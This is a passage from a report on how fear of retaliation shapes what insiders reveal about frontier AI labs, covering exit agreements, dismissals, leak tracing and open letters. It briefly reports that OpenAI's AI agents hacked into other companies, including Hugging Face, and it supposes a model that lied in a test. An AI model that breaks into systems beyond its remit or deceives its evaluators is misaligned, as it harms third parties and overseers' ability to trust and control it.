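# Fear of Retaliation and the Reliability of Insider Accounts of AI Labs

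## What do outsiders know about AI labs, and how much of it depends on insiders?

Insider accounts of AI labs are descriptions of how a company builds, tests and releases AI systems, given by current or former employees, executives, directors or contractors with direct access to that work. Journalists, courts and governments rely on these accounts because outsiders can observe very little of the work themselves. But insiders often depend on the company to pay them, give them references and not sue them, which gives them reasons to say less than they know or to say it differently.

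This report is about frontier AI companies, which people in the field also call labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best existing system. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends what they can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A firm that only builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

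Anyone can open an account and try a lab's released products, but the company's conduct is much harder to see. For example, a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishes a summary. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A lab may also keep some models for its own use, where customers cannot test them.

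A skipped review leaves even less trace, since the product may look the same either way. Skipping it may not break any law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the example, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Evidence of overruled objections remains in messages, meeting minutes and people's memories. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Usually only the people involved know whether anyone protested.

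Outsiders learn about incidents a little more easily, because some incidents have victims who may notice them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into other companies, including the software firm Hugging Face, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Somebody has to read the lab's own records to learn how far a break-in went. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the organisations they affected, some of which might never have found out if it had chosen not to look. The Institute for Law and AI says that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government hears of it.

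### How the facts get out

The public learns what happens inside AI labs in seven main ways. Nearly all of this information originates with an insider, whether a chief executive who approves a safety report or an engineer who copies messages for a reporter.

| Route | Who controls what comes out | Can the public identify the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | Only the company as a whole |
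| Sworn testimony | Whoever asks the questions, and the court or committee in charge | Nearly always |
| Internal investigations | The company or its board, which picks the investigator and decides what to publish | Rarely, though the investigator knows |
| Outside audits | The auditor, on terms the company has agreed or set | The auditor yes, the staff who talked to the auditor usually not |
| Leaks to the press | The leaker, then the journalist | Usually not |
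| Open letters | The organisers, who settle the text | If the signer chooses |
| Surveys | The surveyor, who writes the questions and publishes the totals | No, by design |

Bommasani and colleagues write that developers deliberately disclosed most of the available information about their practices, by choice, by custom or because a law required it, and that disclosure by employees is exceptional. Company reports therefore set the minimum that outsiders know, and that minimum is low. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote its indicators and added companies between the two editions, but the team also found companies that had stopped publishing things they used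 to publish. Companies generally published plenty of safety test results but little about their methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its models had trained on material that overlaps with the tests.

Companies' promises are no easier for outsiders to check. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company explains how it will identify and contain catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young field. Vague wording is a bigger problem for outsiders. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development, which makes it hard to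 tell whether a company kept its word. The vagueness also weakens the position of an insider who thinks the company broke its word, because there may be no definite promise to point to.

A company that controls both its research and its announcements can tell the public something different from what it found. Bommasani and colleagues recall that energy companies' own modelling accurately predicted global warming between the 1960s and the 1980s, while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. The example illustrates the incentive but is not evidence about any particular lab. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper on models that companies use in-house, notes that pressure to publish could also discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would then have to disclose. Insiders would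 then be unaware of the problem too.

In the next three routes, someone other than management questions the staff, with varying freedom. A witness under oath answers questions chosen by lawyers or legislators, usually under their own name, and risks prosecution for lying. An internal investigator may see more documents than any court, but reports to the client. An outside auditor falls somewhere between the two. Labs usually grant auditors access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. That influence may matter for the two outside groups that OpenAI allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in.

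Leaks give outsiders information that the company hasn't chosen to release. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, is based on a set of internal messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. Messages like these preserve what people wrote at the time, before anyone had reason to remember it differently. But whoever hands over the messages chooses which ones to share, and readers can't know what else was in the channel.

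Open letters let many insiders speak at once, but they can include only what all the signatories will accept. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that more than 1,200 people had signed within about a day. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 entries on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the signatory list, of which 267, just under a quarter, were anonymous.

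In another letter, Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the US Defense Secretary. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reports that about half of the 450-odd signers withheld their names. People may be more willing to sign openly when their bosses have signed first, but two letters cannot settle this, because they also differed in subject, in the mix of employers and in whether a government had just threatened a company. The figures do show that a good number of AI staff want to be counted but not named, even on a statement their own executives endorse.

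Anonymous surveys reach people who would not speak under their own names. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organisation that supports insiders with concerns, surveys staff at six labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI promises anonymity and relies on its recruitment method to ensure that respondents work at a lab. It also tells them that it does not rank companies, so that nobody gains by making an employer look better or worse. The survey produces totals, which can show how common a worry is but seldom what happened in a particular incident.

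### Retaliation, corroboration and other terms

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The standard definition, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats, includes current and former members and covers "immoral or illegitimate" practices as well as illegal ones. By this definition, someone who reports a lawful breach of a safety policy is a whistleblower, even if the law does not protect them.

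In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR, they allege that the company's reasons were pretexts and that it punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that the three had more than once violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

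*Retaliation* is harm that someone suffers because they reported a concern or voiced criticism. The three accuse OpenAI of retaliation, while the company says the dismissals were ordinary discipline. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because they depend on why the person was dismissed. Retaliation can also be much milder than dismissal. *Call on AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that urges labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

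A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or action because they fear the consequences. For example, an engineer might read about the dismissals and stop taking permitted calls from outside researchers. The three fired employees warned that their dismissal was having this effect on former colleagues.

A *second-hand account* describes events the speaker learned of from someone else; courts call it hearsay when a party offers it as proof. After leaving, Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. She may be right, but she was repeating what others had told her.

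*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. Balesni and Korbak each say OpenAI told them they were dismissed over how they dealt with outside safety groups. Their accounts give each other some support because each describes what he was told about his own dismissal, but they also wrote a joint letter and could have compared accounts. A dismissal notice stating that reason would be proper corroboration, but Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing.

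A *selection effect* is a distortion that occurs when the people who speak differ from those who stay silent. A reporter who can reach only people who quit a lab in anger will probably hear a more negative account than one who can interview the whole staff.

An *anonymous source* is someone whose identity the recipient does not know, such as the author of an unsigned note to a company hotline. If the recipient knows who the source is but keeps it secret, the source is *confidential*. An example is an employee whose staff badge a journalist has checked before printing "a person at the company". In everyday usage, "anonymous" often covers both. Engadget called the unnamed signers of the Google and OpenAI letter anonymous but also said that all signers were verified current employees, so some of them may well have been confidential sources to whoever did the checking. The difference affects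 how far a reader can trust an account, because a recipient who knows the source can ask follow-up questions and judge how the source got the information.

### Silence and accusation

Silence from insiders is only weak evidence that a lab is safe. Suppose five people know that a lab skipped a review, and each independently has a 10% chance of saying so in public. The public then hears nothing 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the lab did hold the review, and nobody invents a complaint, the public also hears nothing. A reader who started at even odds should therefore be only about 63% confident, after hearing nothing, that the review took place. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how strong the evidence is, because colleagues who answer to the same executive tend to keep quiet together.

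Insiders also stay quiet for reasons other than fear. Some are loyal to their colleagues and to a project they believe in. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts and explain away warnings without any threat from above. Employees who own shares may keep quiet to avoid lowering their value. Insiders also keep some information secret for legitimate reasons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* observes that publishing details of specific safeguards, such as an internal monitoring set-up, could expose weaknesses to attackers.

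Doubt about one's own judgement may be the most underrated of these causes. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the initiative's founder, describes a survey of frontier-lab insiders in which roughly half lacked confidence in their ability to tell whether something they observed was a serious cause for concern. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. *Call on AI companies* found in its conversations with staff that others think reporting would be pointless. Many people also have nothing to report, and outsiders may not be able to tell a contented employee from a frightened one.

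An accuser's courage doesn't prove the accusation. Someone who gives up a salary to make a claim probably believes it, which makes a cynical invention less likely but does much less to rule out an honest error. The accuser may have seen only part of a decision or trusted a colleague's account, and if half of insiders are unsure what counts as serious, some of those who feel sure will be wrong. If speaking is dangerous, those who speak will also tend to be the most certain, the angriest or the ones with the least left to lose, and of these traits only certainty has much to do with being right.

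## What do people inside AI companies have to fear from those above them?

Executives at an AI company can make an insider lose money, a job or the goodwill of people in a small field. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because its former staff leaked the paperwork. The penalties range from a written threat to cancel people's shares, which OpenAI withdrew in 2024, to slights that nobody could prove.

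### Shares and exit agreements

AI labs pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's to keep, after a set period of work. Companies rarely try to take vested equity back. A California employment lawyer quoted in Business Insider called a threat to do so "egregious and unusual."

OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested units until May 2024, when the news site Vox published the papers. To keep the units, staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. It lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed broke it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The blogger Hasnain reproduces a line from a termination letter that gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units.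 Some stood to lose millions of dollars, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign. AIWI says he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later restored the equity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he "did not know this was happening." Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide discretion over staff equity. He approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read the clause or known how managers were using it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. Kwon had himself signed the termination letter, which stated the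 condition in plain language.

OpenAI then gave way and told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). According to Quartz, the exceptions were agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

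OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but it is unclear how much the threat alone kept people quiet. Former staff differ in how seriously they took it. Kokotajlo thought it serious enough to discuss giving up most of his family's wealth. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later founded the testing group METR, wrote that financial penalties never affected her decisions, because she assumed the clause couldn't cover reasonable criticism. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, collects her comment and several others from former employees.

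One of those comments shows how a non-disparagement agreement can keep people quiet even after the company withdraws it. Jeremy Schlatter received an email releasing him from the terms, then noticed that he had also promised never to reveal them, so he could not say he had been released without breaking that promise. He wrote back for permission and got it, but someone less persistent might have stayed quiet. Public confirmations may therefore undercount releases, which is a reason to distrust a figure that AIWI repeats from a forum post, that OpenAI had bound more than 500 former staff and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, found that around half a dozen former employees she already knew had all received releases, and she was confident that OpenAI had retracted the agreement widely.

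OpenAI also had leverage over staff who wanted to sell their shares. The shares had no public market in 2024, so staff could sell only in rounds the company organised. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current ones up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report that thezvi quotes. One former employee asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from a round, and had received no answer when CNBC published its report. OpenAI said it did not expect to change its policy of offering everyone the same access. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market. A listing would weaken this leverage, since shareholders could eventually sell without the company's permission.

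Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though weaker ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that the company had put them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. No leak comparable to OpenAI's has exposed the exit agreements of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so outsiders know less about what those companies ask departing employees to sign.

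### Dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. In a podcast interview that thezvi summarises, he said the trouble began when he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI needed better protection against spies, especially Chinese ones, who might steal its models and methods. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to some of the company's directors, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

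Later, he said, investigators went through his communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked information. Six months earlier, he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. The company objected to a line about preparing for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He also said someone at OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the security memo.

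OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Both sides accept that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board. The best evidence for his version is the remark about the memo, which he heard himself, but he is the only public source for it. An employer who wants to be rid of a critic can usually find some breach of the rules, while critics who did break rules can usually blame their dismissal on something they criticised. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involves the same dispute over motive.

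OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have gained equity worth close to $1 million. He said that the company offered him the equity anyway if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

### Leak hunts and subpoenas

An insider who talks to a reporter in secret avoids these penalties as long as the company can't identify them. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT to identify such insiders. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a database of cases drawn from press reports, the tool could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it a published news article, and it searched for matching internal material and for the people who had access to that material.

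Such a match shows only who could have leaked something. A list of 2,000 people who could open a document is useless, but if only four could, all four are suspects, including the three who said nothing. A cautious source would therefore hold back the details that few colleagues know, which are often the ones a reporter most needs.

The report relies on one unnamed person. AIWI records no response from OpenAI, and it did not ask the companies in its database for comment. Companies also have good reasons to trace leaks, since a leaker might be selling model designs to a competitor. They use the same method to search for thieves and whistleblowers.

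OpenAI has also sought information from its critics through subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. It sent them to at least seven nonprofits in 2025, during its legal fight with co-founder Elon Musk. AIWI says the subpoenas demanded the groups' communications about Musk, details of their funding and their discussions of SB 53, a California AI safety bill. One of the groups lost its insurance cover. Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas, saying OpenAI wanted to know who was funding opponents of its restructuring and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

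The subpoenas went to outsiders, so they are indirect evidence of what employees fear. But an employee who had written to one of those groups in confidence might reasonably have wondered whether the message would reach OpenAI's lawyers.

The clearest sign of fear inside the company came from Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment. He criticised the subpoenas on X, and prefaced his criticism by saying that it was "possibly a risk to my whole career." He saw this risk even though he was a senior employee, revealed no secrets and was commenting on events that newspapers had already covered.

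It is hard to say whether he did. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved his seven-person team, and AIWI says the team's leader became "chief futurist." No public evidence connects the change with his remark, and companies often reorganise teams. He was still working at OpenAI that July.

### Lost influence and the Right to Warn

In June 2024, a few weeks after the exit agreements came to light, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published a letter known as the Right to Warn. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation." They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

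The signatures, which thezvi reproduces, support that. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign openly, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." Google declined to comment.

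Achiam opposed the letter. He argued that staff who cared about catastrophic risk had always been free to say so in public, often with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. He said the fourth request would end that arrangement by letting safety staff publish secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would respond by leaving them out of sensitive meetings.

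On this view, people can lose influence even if no executive is vindictive, because colleagues stop including someone who might go public. A safety researcher who no longer hears about launches can't object to them. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that in her experience colleagues had sought her views on launches even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Askell and Achiam could both be right about their own workplaces. Askell was also describing objections made inside the company, while Achiam was worried about disclosures outside it.

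Barnes gave the fullest list of informal penalties. She wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a few trusted people. A lab might be less willing to collaborate with a critic on research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their colleagues, or lie to other staff about their conduct. She considered these powers, confidentiality agreements and researchers' wish to seem neutral to be bigger obstacles to criticism than the non-disparagement terms. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, warned that technology companies can weaken critics by dividing them from each other (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*).

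People still inside the labs expect much the same. AIWI spoke to the insider who predicted subtle consequences from official reporting, and to another who did not know the company's whistleblowing procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it. Someone who thinks even asking would attract attention is unlikely to file a report.

Hardly any of this is documented the way the exit agreements are, since an executive who gives a lukewarm reference leaves no termination letter. Among AIWI's named whistleblowers, Lukasz Krupski, who worked for the carmaker Tesla, struggled most to find work afterwards. He raised safety concerns, won two legal cases, received about £10,000 and remained unemployed, according to AIWI. In AI, competition between labs may make it easier for critics to find new jobs. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Anthropic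 hired him the same month. But this helps only people whose skills a rival wants and whose complaint is about one company rather than the whole industry.

### How much is known about the other labs?

AIWI's database of anonymous disclosures covers March 2025 to February 2026. Of its 16 cases, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta, one Anthropic and none Google DeepMind.

These cases can't be used to rank companies by how frightened their staff are. AIWI chose its published cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70 it reviewed, and it relied on press reports. Reporters pursue OpenAI harder than most companies, and a lab where everyone was too scared to call a reporter would also have no entries. The cases mostly describe alleged misconduct, not what happened to the people who disclosed it.

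The evidence of fear at xAI is that people withheld their names. One story drew on more than 30 current and former workers, and another on at least half a dozen former staff of xAI and its sister company X. The database describes no case in which xAI punished a source. The Meta cases are similar. An employee leaked an internal policy on chatbots and children, and engineers talked about a disappointing model. Meta confirmed that the policy document was genuine and revised it.

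Google has a longer record of disputes with employees, but little of it concerns Google DeepMind. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, left in 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking managers about a censored search engine for China and then resigned.

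The only Anthropic case is about the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The sources included government officials, and the main pressure they described came from the Pentagon rather than from Anthropic's executives. According to Askell, Anthropic had an anonymous hotline by June 2024 for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Knowing how many people have used it and what happened to them would be more informative than knowing that it exists.

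### Staff who speak freely

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that executives don't generally punish people for talking about danger. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier*, most of them using their own names (Willison, 2026). Several added comments that went well beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

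These current employees are saying that their employer's main activity may need to stop. But they had protection, because senior executives had also signed the letter and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The organisers had also worded it so that many people could agree to it. It does not ask any company to slow down now, and Nolan calls the language careful and slightly vague. It also blames the competitive pressure that "each company" faces, rather than any particular decision or person.

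thezvi quotes a tally from the first evening in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These rates don't reliably measure how safe people feel, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and the labs also differ in how many of their people worry about the subject.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is harder to reconcile with the view that fear keeps insiders quiet. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw the posts within a day or so. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying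 its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed some of Coxon's claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Within a month, Coxon was due to testify before New York's city council, at its speaker's invitation, alongside representatives of AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

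Coxon did give up all his Anthropic equity by leaving, because he had been there for four months and it vests after six. That is an ordinary consequence of quitting early, not retaliation. He still held equity in OpenAI, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and criticised OpenAI anyway, which suggests that the old threat to vested shares no longer worried him. He was also leaving the industry, so he needed a good reference less than someone hoping to move to another lab.

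He also told Mills, in a remark that attracted less attention, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. So the most widely read insider warning of the year contained no allegation that anybody at Anthropic had broken a rule or hidden a test result. The episode shows that a departing researcher could condemn the whole enterprise and that senior colleagues could agree in public, but not how Anthropic would have treated an accusation against one of its managers.

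### Which statements are risky?

Achiam's condition from 2024, that staff may warn as much as they like if they keep secrets, restricts some statements much more than others. Anyone can say that AI might cause human extinction, because the claim needs no inside information. But to say that a particular manager shortened a particular test, an employee has to use something learned at work. Barnes similarly pointed out that confidentiality agreements cover any criticism based on what a person observed inside the company. A company can therefore let its staff discuss extinction and still, without any malice, prevent them from describing what happened in a recent meeting.

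The condition does not explain everything. OpenAI's old exit agreements prohibited even general criticism that used no secrets. Achiam followed his own rule when he criticised the subpoenas, but he was still nervous. If his remark was dangerous, it was because he was opposing something his employer was doing at the time.

Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic and urging their own employers to resist Pentagon pressure for looser limits on military AI. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The letter eventually drew nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

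| Letter | Employers' position | Signers who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, 2024 | OpenAI welcomed debate; Google declined to comment | 4 of the 5 serving employees |
| Google and OpenAI staff on military AI, 2026 | Both reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon | About half of the first 450 or so |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | 267 of an early 1,134 |

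The order is consistent with the idea that people sign more openly when their employer agrees with them, but the Right to Warn letter adds only five current employees to the comparison, which is too few to settle the question.

Criticism of a named executive is probably the riskiest kind, and public examples from people who intend to stay are scarce. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he questioned whether its leaders had really been unaware of the exit terms. Another employee had already resigned before asking Altman, in a company Slack channel, how he expected people to trust him with powerful AI after threatening departing staff. The messages behind Lovely's article for Semafor are a partial exception, since they show OpenAI employees getting the company's president to back down. But the employees were writing to colleagues, and the messages became public only because somebody leaked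 them.

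## How does fear change what gets said?

Instead of making a statement they think is risky, an insider can keep quiet, tone it down, save it until they have left the company, let someone else make it, or say the opposite of what they believe. Suppose an engineer knows that her lab launched a model without finishing a safety review. If she keeps quiet, outsiders can't tell her apart from an engineer at a lab that did finish its review. Her other options all put something on the record, but it may be misleading.

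### Softening, waiting and passing it on

A frightened employee who knows that a review was skipped before a launch might tell an internal investigator only that she "would have liked more time for the review." The remark is true, and anyone who already knew about the launch would understand it. An investigator who didn't know would probably take it for an ordinary complaint about deadlines. Listeners can try to correct for frightened people's understatement, but then they will sometimes conclude that a review was skipped when the speaker only wanted another week for it.

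An insider who fears retaliation might wait until she has resigned to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both criticised their employers publicly as they left or soon afterwards. The public may then hear about a decision too late to change it, from someone whose memory of it has had time to fade. Waiting also creates a selection effect, because the frankest accounts then come from people who left.

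Some witnesses wait to speak until others do. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models employees who each see whether a boss commits an offence and then decide whether to accuse. In the model, retaliation is more likely when an accusation fails, so each accuser is safer if somebody else accuses too. Pei and Strulovici also say it is well documented that victims sometimes delay their accusations, and they cite a model by Lee and Suen that explains why. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that someone invented an accusation.

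The engineer could also tell a friend on another team, who tells a reporter. The reporter then has a second-hand account from someone who may have misunderstood the engineer and can't answer detailed questions. If the engineer tells three friends and all three talk to the reporter, the reporter may think there are three witnesses.

Insiders who are afraid to speak alone can speak as a group. *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice* calls such groups "collective shields" and argues that they work because they make up for the disbelief and lack of support that a lone whistleblower often faces. It also argues that some social groups find it harder than others to blow the whistle at all, so the people who speak up alone are not a fair sample of those who know something. However, readers of a joint statement often can't tell how many of the people behind it saw the events it describes.

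### Agreeing in public

An engineer who fears retaliation might praise a launch despite having private doubts about it. Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, calls this *preference falsification*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his book's definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures." People falsify that preference when they choose to express a different one in public. This can mislead outsiders more than silence does, because a listener who hears ten engineers praise a launch will count ten opinions in its favour.

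Kuran also uses the term *knowledge falsification* for misrepresenting what one knows, which people often do to maintain a false preference. An engineer who has praised the launch can't easily mention the unfinished review. Kuran described the pressures behind preference falsification as "perceived" in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. Staff can therefore hide their views even when an executive has never threatened anyone.

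People dislike misrepresenting their views, Kuran told Mounk, and many would stop if enough others went first. How many others they need varies from person to person. Suppose ten engineers all privately oppose a launch. One will object whatever happens, another will object once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up objecting. But if the engineer who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, the first engineer objects and nobody follows. All ten still privately oppose the launch, but the record shows only one objector.

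*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used this idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. A government can look unshakeable and then lose its support after a small rise in visible opposition. The theory is hard to test because it depends on thresholds that nobody can observe beforehand, and it can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. Kuran accepts that it can't predict when a revolution will start. In the interview, he pointed out that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor whose death set off the Arab Spring. The safest conclusion for someone judging a lab is that the number of open critics is a poor guide to the number of private ones.

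People on either side of a dispute may hide their views. Kuran gave Mounk the example of Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's movement came to power by speaking for religious people who had hidden their views under a secular state. It then became repressive itself, and Kuran said a movement for secularism was growing again. Similarly, once criticising a chief executive has become normal at a company, employees who still support that person may keep quiet or join in. A sudden wave of criticism may therefore reveal what staff thought all along, or it may come from staff conforming to the new norm.

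### Saying only what seems safe

People also hold back because they expect their listeners to misunderstand. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls one form of this *testimonial smothering*, in which a speaker limits her testimony to what her audience seems able to understand. Joly Chock and Matheson set out Dotson's three conditions in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. The testimony must be risky, meaning the audience could easily misunderstand it and form false beliefs that do harm. The audience must have shown the speaker that it isn't equipped to understand. And this inability must come, or appear to come, from "pernicious ignorance", a predictable gap in understanding that harms other people.

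One of Dotson's examples is women of colour who keep quiet about domestic violence because they know some listeners would take their accounts as support for a stereotype of violent Black men, which would harm their whole community. A woman in this position may have no reason to fear the listener personally, but she expects her true account to leave the listener with a false and damaging belief.

Dotson was writing about oppressed groups, and a job in AI research doesn't usually put someone in one, so the concept applies to labs only by analogy. Still, something similar could happen there. A researcher whose model lied in a contrived test might not mention it to a reporter who has just asked whether the model is alive, because she expects a silly headline. An insider who considers a lab dangerous might leave out the tests it passed, expecting listeners to conclude that everything is fine.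 So what gets left out can be alarming or reassuring. Promising confidentiality wouldn't recover it, but an interviewer who clearly understood the subject might.

Joly Chock and Matheson defend this kind of self-silencing. They argue that the speaker is partly protecting her audience from error, and that she may do so without asking them first. Their argument is reasonable for a private conversation with one ignorant listener, but less convincing for testimony to a committee or a newspaper, where people who would have understood also lose the information.

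Dotson's definition covers speakers who leave out everything the audience can't handle. *A taxonomy of testimonial smothering*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, adds cases in which some of the relevant content remains. These partial accounts are probably more common among insiders than empty ones, and they are harder to spot because the listener still learns something.

### What does silence prove?

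The effect of fear on silence is easy to calculate with made-up numbers. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is hiding a serious safety failure. If there is a failure, ten people know about it, and each decides independently whether to speak. For now, assume that nobody reports a failure that didn't happen.

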